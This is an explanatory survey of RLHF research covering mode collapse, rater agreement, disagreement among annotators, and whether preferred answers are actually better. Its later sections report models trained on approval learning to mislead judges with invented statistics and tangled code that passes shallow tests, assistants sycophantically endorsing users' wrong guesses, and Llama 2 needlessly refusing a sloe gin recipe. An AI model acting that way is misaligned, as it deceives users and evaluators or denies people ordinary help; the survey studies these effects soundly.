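OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated text and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so the two models can be compared. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described how narrow the outputs of text-davinci-002 had become. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97. When asked whether bugs are real, it almost always replied that there was no one answer. If janus changed a sentence partway through this reply, the model often returned to the same ending. Making the sampling more random didn't restore normal variety and eventually produced gibberish.

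Janus was among those who had wrongly blamed RLHF for mode collapse. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, a later post from the same company, Conjecture, tried some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003, and the preference for 97 disappeared. Across several prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of either fine-tuned model. The post suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF may have helped by keeping the model close to its starting point, since ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

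Other users had the opposite impression. One commenter found text-davinci-003 much narrower at poetry, where it kept writing cheerful rhymes even when told not to. The commenter also questioned the post's measure, which was how evenly the model spread its probability over the next word, because a model can vary its wording and still tell the same story. In one well-known case, a model trained with RLHF to write positive text ended its stories with a wedding party, whatever had happened earlier.

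It remains unclear from the dispute which objective preserves more variety, because the post tested only a few prompts and OpenAI had published little about how the two models' training differed. Korbak and colleagues' pretraining experiments provide slight evidence that conditioning can itself narrow outputs. Conditional training made word choice somewhat less varied than ordinary pretraining did, although none of their methods caused a severe collapse.

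Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison, between RLHF and imitation of example answers, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They found that RLHF models performed better on prompts unlike those in training, but that their outputs were much less varied. This is stronger evidence that reward training reduces variety, though it does not show how much variety a model conditioned on ratings would keep.

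*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the loss to the preference labels. It argues that raters tend to prefer familiar text, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. Suppose the learned score is an answer's true quality q(y) plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, where α measures the liking for familiar text. The best RLHF policy is then proportional to

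$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,q(y)/\beta}$$

If α is zero, two equally good answers keep their original proportions. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the exponent on the reference probability is 6. If the reference model used two equally good story openings 60% and 40% of the time, they would then appear 92% and 8% of the time.

Conditioning on approval doesn't remove this bias. If the chance of approval rises with familiarity in the same way, conditioning on one approval gives an exponent of 1.5, which raises the more common opening from 60% to 65%. Conditioning on ten independent approvals raises it to 92%, the same as the reward does. In this example, the loss of variety depends on the raters' taste and how strongly training applies it, not on whether training uses reward or conditioning.

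Feedback methods can also reduce variety in other ways. Hübotter and colleagues found that when the teacher was shown the student's original attempt, the teacher was more likely to repeat the same approach. After training, the student's entropy (its uncertainty about the next word) was 0.23, compared with 0.38 when the teacher's prompt left the attempt out, and its accuracy was about four points lower.

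### Outcomes that depend on luck

Conditioning on success can favour worse answers when success was partly luck. Suppose raters give a plain explanation four stars out of five every time. A joking explanation gets five stars from 20% of raters and one star from the rest, an average of 1.8. If the developer asks for a five-star answer, the conditioned model will always joke, because only jokes received five stars. Generating more answers doesn't help, since the same thing happens in every round. Reward training on the average rating favours the plain explanation and, with β at 1, multiplies its odds over the joking one by about nine.

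Yes-or-no judgments don't reverse the order in this way. An answer that more raters approve of always gains on one that fewer approve of, but the gain can be slow. Suppose 90% of raters approve of a careful answer and 30% approve of a careless one, but the reference model writes the careful one only 10% of the time. Conditioning on one approval raises the careful answer's share to only 25%. Repeating the process on the model's new answers raises it to 50%, then 75%, then 90%. This may partly explain why learning from new answers helped Luo and colleagues so much.

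A record of only success or failure also leaves out how bad the failures were. For example, an agent might update a company's database and make a backup first in half of its runs. The update always succeeds with a backup, but without one it destroys the data in 1% of runs and succeeds in the rest. A model conditioned on success will still skip the backup in 49.7% of runs, because nearly all the runs without a backup are also recorded as successes. If the developer instead gives a reward of −100 for destroyed data and 0 otherwise, skipping the backup lowers the average reward by one point. With β at 0.1, the best policy divides the odds of skipping it by about 22,000. But the training has to include enough runs for the rare data loss to appear, and the developer has to assign a number to the damage.

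When several people can rate an answer, a developer can avoid much of the problem by labelling it with its average rating or predicted chance of approval. This is harder for actions whose consequences happen only once. Written feedback can help if the critic examines how the agent worked as well as the result. A critic who reads the agent's commands can object that it made no backup before an update, even if the update succeeds. The model then learns to associate that run with criticism, so asking it for work that would earn unqualified praise makes it less likely to skip the backup.

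## How far human raters agree with each other

In most studies of summaries and chat, two people comparing the same pair of outputs pick the same one between 60% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing. How much their disagreement matters depends on whether it comes from mistakes or from real differences in what people want.

### Measured rates

In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, two raters chose the same summary of a Reddit post 72% of the time in the training data and 73% of the time in the main evaluations. Korbak and colleagues later gave this rate as 68%, lower than either figure in the original appendix. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons that the researchers had labelled heavily, and about 73% of the time across the training data. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The figures involving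 researchers exclude cases where either person had no preference, which probably makes agreement look slightly higher than it was.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Newly hired raters, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening probably doesn't explain the agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, whom Anthropic had chosen mainly for the quality of their conversations with its early assistant. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, four raters judged each pair of responses. All four had degrees and had passed a test on easy pairs, but their agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds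 of task.

| Task | Options | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2019) | 4 | Rater and researcher | 38% |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | 2 | Two raters | 72% |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | 2 | Rater and researcher | 77% |
| Requests to InstructGPT (2022) | 4 to 9, ranked | Two raters | 73% |
| Chats with Anthropic's assistant (2022) | 2 | Rater and researcher | 63% |
| Instructions of 11 kinds (2024) | 2 | One rater and the other three | 67% |

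The 38% in the first row comes from Ziegler and colleagues, whose raters picked the best of four summaries. Guessing would have given 25% there, not 50%. Cohen's kappa allows for such differences by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate two raters would reach if they chose each option as often as they do now but without looking at the items. With two options that raters choose equally often, p_e is 0.5, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.4, or 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. On another task, where Ziegler and colleagues asked for text with a particular sentiment, raters matched researchers 44% of the time. With four equally popular options, that gives a kappa of 0.25, which is higher than the 0.2 for 60% agreement between two equally popular options.

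Kappa also corrects for lopsided ratings. If two raters each call 90% of answers safe, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of zero.

Recent studies have not found higher agreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), models continued conversations that professional writers had scripted, and five raters judged each reply. The average kappa was 0.33, equivalent to about 67% agreement on a balanced choice between two options, and all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. However, the raters compared each reply with the writer's own for content and style, and said whether it was a reasonable thing to say, rather than stating a preference.

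de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, did study preferences. They took 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's data and had three new raters judge each one. Agreement was 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters, which corresponds to about 63% agreement between two raters. The new raters matched the original labels 59% of the time.

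### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that every rater picks it with probability p, and that raters make their errors independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement a is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If raters agree 70% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. A majority of three would be right 91% of the time, and a majority of five 95%. On these assumptions, modest agreement is enough to produce reliable labels if the developer pays several raters to judge each pair.

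Stiennon and colleagues' results fit this calculation well. If raters agree with each other and with researchers 72% of the time, the majority choice of three raters should match the researchers 78% of the time, and they measured 77%. This doesn't show that the raters were right, because the calculation treats any misconception they share with the researchers as the correct answer.

Suppose that on one pair in five, the worse answer has a feature that appeals to every rater, such as a confident tone. Each rater is right 82% of the time on ordinary pairs and 18% of the time on these. Two raters still agree 70% of the time, as before, but each rater is now right only 69% of the time overall, and a majority of five is right 77% of the time. Adding more raters can never raise the majority's accuracy above 80%.

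The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. Raters would reach the same 70% if they agreed on 90% of comparisons in an easy half of the data and guessed on the other half. A majority vote of five raters would then be right almost every time on the easy half but no better than chance on the rest.

### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets built largely from real users' requests. Four raters compared each pair of answers in MultiPref, and three to five raters scored each answer in HelpSteer2. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. They then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often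 several to a pair.

| What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| What the request meant | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether the content was safe | 16% | 0% |
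| Other disputes about refusing | 9% | 8% |

Most of these disagreements are about what a good answer looks like, and few would disappear if raters were more careful. However, assigning causes to them also took judgment. When three of the researchers classified the same samples, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

Some raters are **careless**. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. But carelessness seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement among the raters who remain in a typical study. de Langis and colleagues tracked what raters read by blurring the text on screen except where they moved the mouse. Raters often skipped the ends of answers, especially the answer they rejected. Yet pairs of raters who disagreed had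 read almost exactly as much as pairs who agreed. They had also read slightly more slowly and switched between the two answers more often, which looks more like hesitation over a hard choice than haste. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the workers with the poorest agreement did not improve their preference model.

**Vague instructions** cause disagreement when raters interpret them differently. A user in HelpSteer2 wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One answer described the merits of such a server, and the other imitated its command prompt. The user could have wanted either, and the raters had no way to tell which. Rating criteria can also be vague. In *Safe RLHF*, raters who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69% on helpfulness and 66.5% on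 safety, presumably because raters no longer had to decide how to weigh one against the other.

Raters may also make different assumptions about the model. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car can drive it without error. In their experiment, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. The experiment involved agents choosing paths, but the same could happen when a rater judges a risky command that a coding model proposes to run.

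Many comparisons are near-ties. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the rater's skill and how similar the summaries were. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained policy. In pilot studies by Subasic and colleagues, raters could say whether a reply was reasonable but could not consistently say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the team switched to a yes-or-no question. Disagreement about a near-tie does little harm if the label records a small difference, but a single rater's forced choice is recorded the same way as a strong preference.

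Raters who **lack expertise** miss errors. One disputed request in HelpSteer2 asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a group in number theory, and an answer proposed the sieve of Eratosthenes. The sieve finds prime numbers, not generators, but a rater who doesn't know that can easily think the answer is good. If most of the raters lack the knowledge, the lone dissenter may be the only one who is right, and a majority vote will then remove the correct label.

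Experts can settle questions like this, but they also disagree when a question calls for judgment. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine professionals who had scored business proposals generated from patents. The researchers first tested how often a language model, given no examples, gave exactly the same score as each expert. It matched one expert 34% of the time and another 2%, which suggests that the two used very different standards. After the researchers adjusted the model to individual experts, it matched them 36% of the time on technical validity but only 4% on innovativeness, which a reader can't judge from the proposal alone. These figures are indirect evidence about the experts, because they also reflect the model's weaknesses.

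Finally, raters disagree because they have different values and experiences. When a user in MultiPref asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer listed some and the other said there were none. Raters with different views about animals would disagree about which answer was better, however carefully they compared them.

Aroyo and colleagues designed their dataset to reveal such differences in safety judgments. Most datasets have three to five raters per item, too few to compare groups. In theirs, 104 people in the United States, from several age and ethnic groups, each judged the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The ranking of ethnic groups by how much their members agreed with each other depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most on a standard measure of reliability, while White raters agreed most when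 the researchers counted how many people gave the most popular answer. This can happen when a group gives the same answer to most conversations, since that raises both raw agreement and the agreement expected by chance.

Agreement within a group doesn't show whether the group's standards differ from another's. Aroyo and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an earlier study, in which African American and LGBTQ raters rated toxicity significantly differently from raters in neither group. A preference model trained on ratings from a pool without these groups would not reflect this difference.

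### Whether raters repeat their own judgments

Asking a rater the same question twice helps separate random error from a stable difference of opinion. Suppose two raters agree with each other 70% of the time. If each also repeats their own earlier choice only 70% of the time, random variation is enough to explain the disagreement. If each repeats it 95% of the time, they must be applying different standards.

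There is little direct evidence of how often raters change their minds. Lin and colleagues had experts rescore some proposals after about three months, and only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. Another 37.5% rose by one point, and 25% fell by one. These figures are all multiples of one-eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores. The experts were also scoring proposals, not choosing between two answers, and a preference can stay the same if both scores move together. The result shows that experts can change their minds, but it is too little evidence to estimate how often raters do.

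A rater's choice can also depend on how the developer asks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a study in which preferences inferred from people's ratings of single answers differed significantly from the preferences they gave when ranking answers side by side. Stiennon and colleagues did find that raters' preferences were stable as a group. They repeatedly included comparisons between an early model's summaries and Reddit users' summaries in new batches, and the share of raters who preferred each stayed roughly constant. But individual raters could have changed their minds in both directions without changing that share.

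Disagreement is therefore noise when a rater would give a different label after reading more carefully, learning a relevant fact or simply being asked again, and information when each rater would stand by their choice even if they knew everything the others know. Letting raters discuss their choices can help distinguish the two. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with each other about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed, and 65% to 80% of the time in other cases. Much of their disagreement must have come from things one of them had overlooked or interpreted differently, although people also give way to colleagues in discussion without being persuaded. We shouldn't expect such a large effect among strangers with different values.

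When two responses are about equally good, a single rater's choice may be random, but an even split among many raters is still informative. A population with divided preferences can also split evenly, so the developer has to ask a further question, such as how strongly each rater feels, to tell the two cases apart.

### What a single score does with a divided population

Suppose that 60% of people firmly prefer answer A to answer B, and 40% firmly prefer B. If the developer reduces the labels to a majority vote, the votes for the losing answer disappear from the data before training starts. With only five randomly chosen raters, the minority's choice, B, will win the vote 32% of the time.

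If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, training on every label keeps the minority in the data, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a reward lead of only 0.41. But if the reference model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy writes A 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer B rarely get it. Zhang and colleagues found that standard preference models predict about as large a lead on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agree, which can make this worse.

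With three or more answers, there may be no good way to combine raters' preferences into one ranking. Lambert connects this problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet all of a short list of fairness conditions. One condition is that the group's order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and Bradley–Terry scores violate it.

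Suppose that 60% of users like a long answer best, then a medium one, then a short one. The other 40% like the medium answer best, then the short one, then the long one. So 60% prefer long to medium and 60% prefer long to short, but everyone prefers medium to short. If the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, the fitted score for the medium answer is about 0.3 higher than for the long one, as if 58% of users preferred medium to long. This result may be acceptable, because the medium answer is nobody's last choice. But by using this training formula, the developer makes a decision about fairness, perhaps without having considered it.

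### Ways to represent disagreement

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a single score. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier tests of these alternatives mostly used simulated disagreement, with features and frequencies set by the researchers, so there is less evidence on how they work with real raters.

One proposal is to predict how widely raters' scores for each answer will vary, as well as their average. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to do this using every rater's label, including ties and the difference between a slight and a strong preference. It predicted raters' choices about as well as an ordinary preference model did. Given one pair of answers that raters strongly disputed and one that they agreed on, it identified the disputed pair about 60% of the time. A version trained on the full range of raters' scores did so 65% of the time, while ordinary preference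 models did slightly worse than chance. A developer who relied on these predictions would still miss many disputes.

Predicting that raters will disagree also doesn't settle what the model should do. The developer could drop the pair from training, have the model ask what the user meant, or set a fixed policy, such as refusing whenever any substantial group thinks it should. The model may then score worse in evaluations because of that choice. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers. In the 21 disputes about whether to refuse, the judge always preferred the answer that complied. Models that asked for clarification of an unclear request lost in five of six cases.

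Another approach is to **weight groups explicitly**. Suppose a group of 60% values answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, and a group of 40% values A at 0 and B at 1. A has the higher population average, 1.2 to 1.0. The answers tie if the groups get equal weight, and B wins if the rule is to protect the worst-off group. Setting a minimum for one group's average score, a constraint that Latham and Moharrami studied, is a compromise between these rules.

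All of them need values that mean the same thing for both groups, which comparisons don't provide. Bradley–Terry scores reflect how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If nearly everyone in one group slightly prefers bullet points, the scores of the two options will be further apart than in a group divided over something that some members find deeply offensive. Someone also has to choose the groups. Aroyo and colleagues used three age groups and four main ethnic groups, and acknowledge that this simplifies the population. Their 104 raters included only 21 to 25 people from each of those ethnic groups. A share estimated from 21 people has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided, so only large differences between groups would be clear on a single conversation.

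Developers can avoid some of these decisions by letting users choose. This works best for length, format and technical level, because giving one user a short answer doesn't stop another from getting a long one. These preferences cause much of the disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data. Letting users choose works less well when other people bear the consequences, as when someone asks for help to hurt an animal or a neighbour. User preference also shouldn't decide matters of fact, because users who prefer a false answer are no better off getting it.

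Users may also find it hard to explain what they want. Lin and colleagues asked their nine experts to write down how they scored proposals, then gave each expert's criteria to a model they were adjusting to imitate that expert. Adding the criteria to the expert's professional background made the model less accurate for seven experts and more accurate for only one. The experts wrote their criteria after the original scoring, so some may have described standards different from the ones they had used. But people also judge by things they can't easily put into words, and a system that learns from a user's choices may pick up preferences that a settings page would miss.

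## Whether the answers people prefer are better or safer

Raters who agree with each other may still choose the worse answer. To find out how often they do, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same preferences, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or a separate search for errors. Preference correlates only weakly with some kinds of quality but clearly more strongly with others, although critics of human feedback often claim that the correlation is weak in general.

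### Errors that raters overlook

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one of the first careful tests, measured quality by counting errors in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The ten kinds of error included factual mistakes, repetition, harmful content and refusals of reasonable requests. One group of crowdworkers marked which errors each output contained, and a different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own standards. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating.

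Refusals lowered ratings the most. Factual mistakes and misstatements of the source lowered them much less, although someone relying on a news summary would probably care more about those. Six of the ten kinds of error had some effect. The other four, which included harmful content, each appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, too few to show how much raters minded them.

The same study found that crowdworkers are an imperfect measure of error. The researchers sometimes showed them an output written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they were instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression seems to have affected the rest of their judgments.

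In a second experiment, the researchers therefore checked 300 outputs for each kind of error themselves. They had also given the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or hesitantly. Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, especially when the answer was assertive. Crowdworkers also thought hesitant answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

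Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. This doesn't prove that raters reward a confident tone, because better answers may also sound more confident. Complex language correlated with quality at 0.53, and raters may have had good reason to prefer it, since the researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used stricter measures of quality. They trained models of 7 billion parameters with RLHF on two tasks and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. In the first task, the models answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Several readers without a time limit had determined the right answers. In the second, the models wrote short programs, which counted as correct only if they passed all of their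 tests, 34 on average. The 35 judges of the reading task had three minutes per answer. The ten student programmers who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
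| Programming | The two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward, judges were wrong about 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models had learned to invent convincing statistics, argue consistently for wrong answers, and write tangled programs that passed the few simple tests a person was likely to try. The judges kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

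Suppose half of all programs are correct and judges approve 90% of the correct ones. With the false approval rates for programming in the table, an approved program would be correct 75% of the time before training and 65% afterwards. Approval would still be evidence of quality after training, but weaker than before.

As a check, the researchers also trained models for correctness instead of approval. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, though the programming reward only imitated human judgment. The researchers chose it because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It was a fair imitation, since people's verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward and 0.63 with each other's. Their verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with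 whether the program was correct.

### Quality that experts can recognise

The judges in those experiments had a few minutes to find errors that were hard to see. Experts comparing work in their own field do better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 practising lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks. To create differences in quality, they told Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write excellent, good and intermediate versions of each document, varying traits such as precision, completeness and depth of analysis.

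When lawyers compared two versions, they chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. On other tasks, the same lawyers marked versions against a detailed rubric written by legal experts, and the version meant to be better came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7 for the rubrics. The rubrics did badly partly because two versions of different quality got the same mark on about three-quarters of the criteria. Better rubrics might separate them, so the result doesn't show that comparisons are always the better method.

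The figure of 66.9% also depends on how different the versions were. The team had considered other ways of varying quality, such as using models of different sizes, and an AI judge agreed with the intended order up to 90% of the time for some of them. They chose a harder set to avoid trivial comparisons. On that set, GPT-5.4 picked the better version in 69 of 100 pairs of excellent and good documents, and in 67 of 100 pairs of good and intermediate ones. The lawyers did about as well. Some of their apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments, because a model told to write an excellent document doesn't always produce one.

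About 17 lawyers judged each pair of quality levels for each task. If each lawyer chooses correctly 66.9% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The ranking from the lawyers' pooled comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended ranking, compared with only 0.150 for the ranking from rubric scores. This is evidence against the claim that preference is always a weak guide to quality.

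Length is a possible explanation, because the better versions were usually longer and raters tend to like longer answers. The researchers brought lawyers back for 300 more comparisons, after regenerating the worse version so that whichever version had been longer was now shorter. To separate the effect of length from that of quality, they assumed that being longer helps an excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it. On that assumption, about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length.

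If we apply this roughly to the overall result, about 11 of the 16.9 percentage points by which the lawyers beat chance would be associated with length. With length held equal, they would choose the better version about 56% of the time. This adjustment may understate how well the lawyers judge quality, because a legal memo that deals with more exceptions is usually both longer and better. We can't tell from the experiment whether they valued the extra analysis or were impressed by the extra pages.

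### Agreement with the user

A rater can also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. When the researchers used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen, agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors.

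This analysis relies on GPT-4's judgment of what is truthful, and agreeing with users is not a fault when they are right. The researchers therefore also compared well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with answers that corrected it. People tended to prefer the corrections, but not reliably. The labels therefore show that people like agreement, sometimes enough to choose it over the truth, but not that they generally prefer falsehood.

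Five assistants trained with human feedback were all sycophantic, as we would expect if they had learned from such labels. When asked which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, GPT-4 correctly said hydrogen. When the question included a tentative guess of nitrogen, it told the user they were correct. Wrong suggestions like this lowered accuracy by as much as 27%, in Meta's Llama 2. But all five assistants had also learned from text written by people, who often defer to each other, so we can't tell from their behaviour alone how much of the sycophancy came from preference labels.

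Flattery is harder to measure when people ask for personal advice, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare a reply with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the verdicts of a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict where the community had blamed the person asking, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or challenged them.

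In all three experiments, people rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also more likely to want advice from the same source again. Yet those replies left them 25% to 62% more convinced that they were right, and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received supportive replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed these effects on judgment.

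If we accept the community's verdict, this is good evidence that people preferred worse advice in the imagined conflicts. The evidence from real conflicts is weaker because nobody independent had decided who was at fault, and someone who has been treated badly may be right not to apologise.

The experiments also compared support only with disapproval. The researchers left out a neutral reply because people often read neutral replies as support. The higher ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for flattery. Later work suggests this is a large part of the explanation. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people evaluate replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings of trust and competence rose from critical replies to neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell when the flattery became excessive.

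Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar limit to the appeal of flattery. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They told one to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions. They measured accuracy with TruthfulQA while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

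| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with the accurate version | Satisfaction, compared with the accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be accurate | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People clearly liked the accurate version least, but they liked the sycophantic versions no more than the ordinary one. The ordinary model was already quite sycophantic, so it may have given users all the agreement they wanted. These results don't show that people preferred wrong answers, because accuracy and ratings came from different tasks, and the policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, had no right answer. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its honesty, so a more tactful version might have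 been accurate without losing approval.

In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote emails, and each person revised theirs using feedback from one version. An AI grader using the marking scheme of an English exam found no significant difference between versions in the quality of the final emails. The tasks may have been too easy for better feedback to matter.

People often choose a sycophantic chatbot even after trying the alternatives. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose it mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People may therefore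 choose a chatbot because they prefer its company, and a developer would be wrong to read that choice as a judgment of its advice.

### Ratings and votes from the public

Companies also collect judgments from users of their products, who have no instructions and no duty to check anything. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

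The case shows that favourable user ratings can accompany a change that the developer considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

Chatbot Arena collects public preferences on a much larger scale. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. It has no independent measure of quality to check the votes against. Wen and colleagues object that the voters are anonymous and untrained, and often spend only about a minute on a comparison. Their experiment supports the objection, since training on Arena votes made wrong answers more convincing without making the model much more accurate. However, they tested the model on questions about long passages, and votes may be a better guide to the quality of answers to the casual requests visitors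 usually enter.

Style and length affect the votes too. The site's operators responded by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula. In a simplified version with length alone, the probability that answer A beats answer B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma d)}}$$

where r_A and r_B are the two models' scores, d is how much longer A's answer is, and γ is the effect of length, estimated from the votes. If voters like long answers, γ absorbs that effect and a model no longer rises in the ranking just by writing more. The operators found that length was the most influential feature of style and that some models changed places after the correction. But the correction has the same difficulty as the experiment with lawyers. If longer answers win partly because they are more complete, it also removes credit that a model has earned.

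*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) made a separate criticism, that some large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. The operators disputed its analysis and replied that every developer could test models before release. Publishing only the best result could inflate a model's score. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. This would happen even if every voter always recognised the better answer, so it is a problem with the ranking rather than with human preference.

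### Refusals and safety

People can prefer an unsafe answer to a safe one, most clearly when the safe answer is a refusal. But the refusals that Hosking and colleagues counted were all of reasonable requests, so the raters were right to mark them down. When asked how to make sloe gin, for instance, Llama 2 warned that this might be illegal and suggested looking for safe alternatives, which didn't help the user or make anyone safer.

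The same result doesn't show how raters treat justified refusals. Someone who asks for help forging a signature will probably rate a refusal low, but an outside rater told to consider harm might rate it high.

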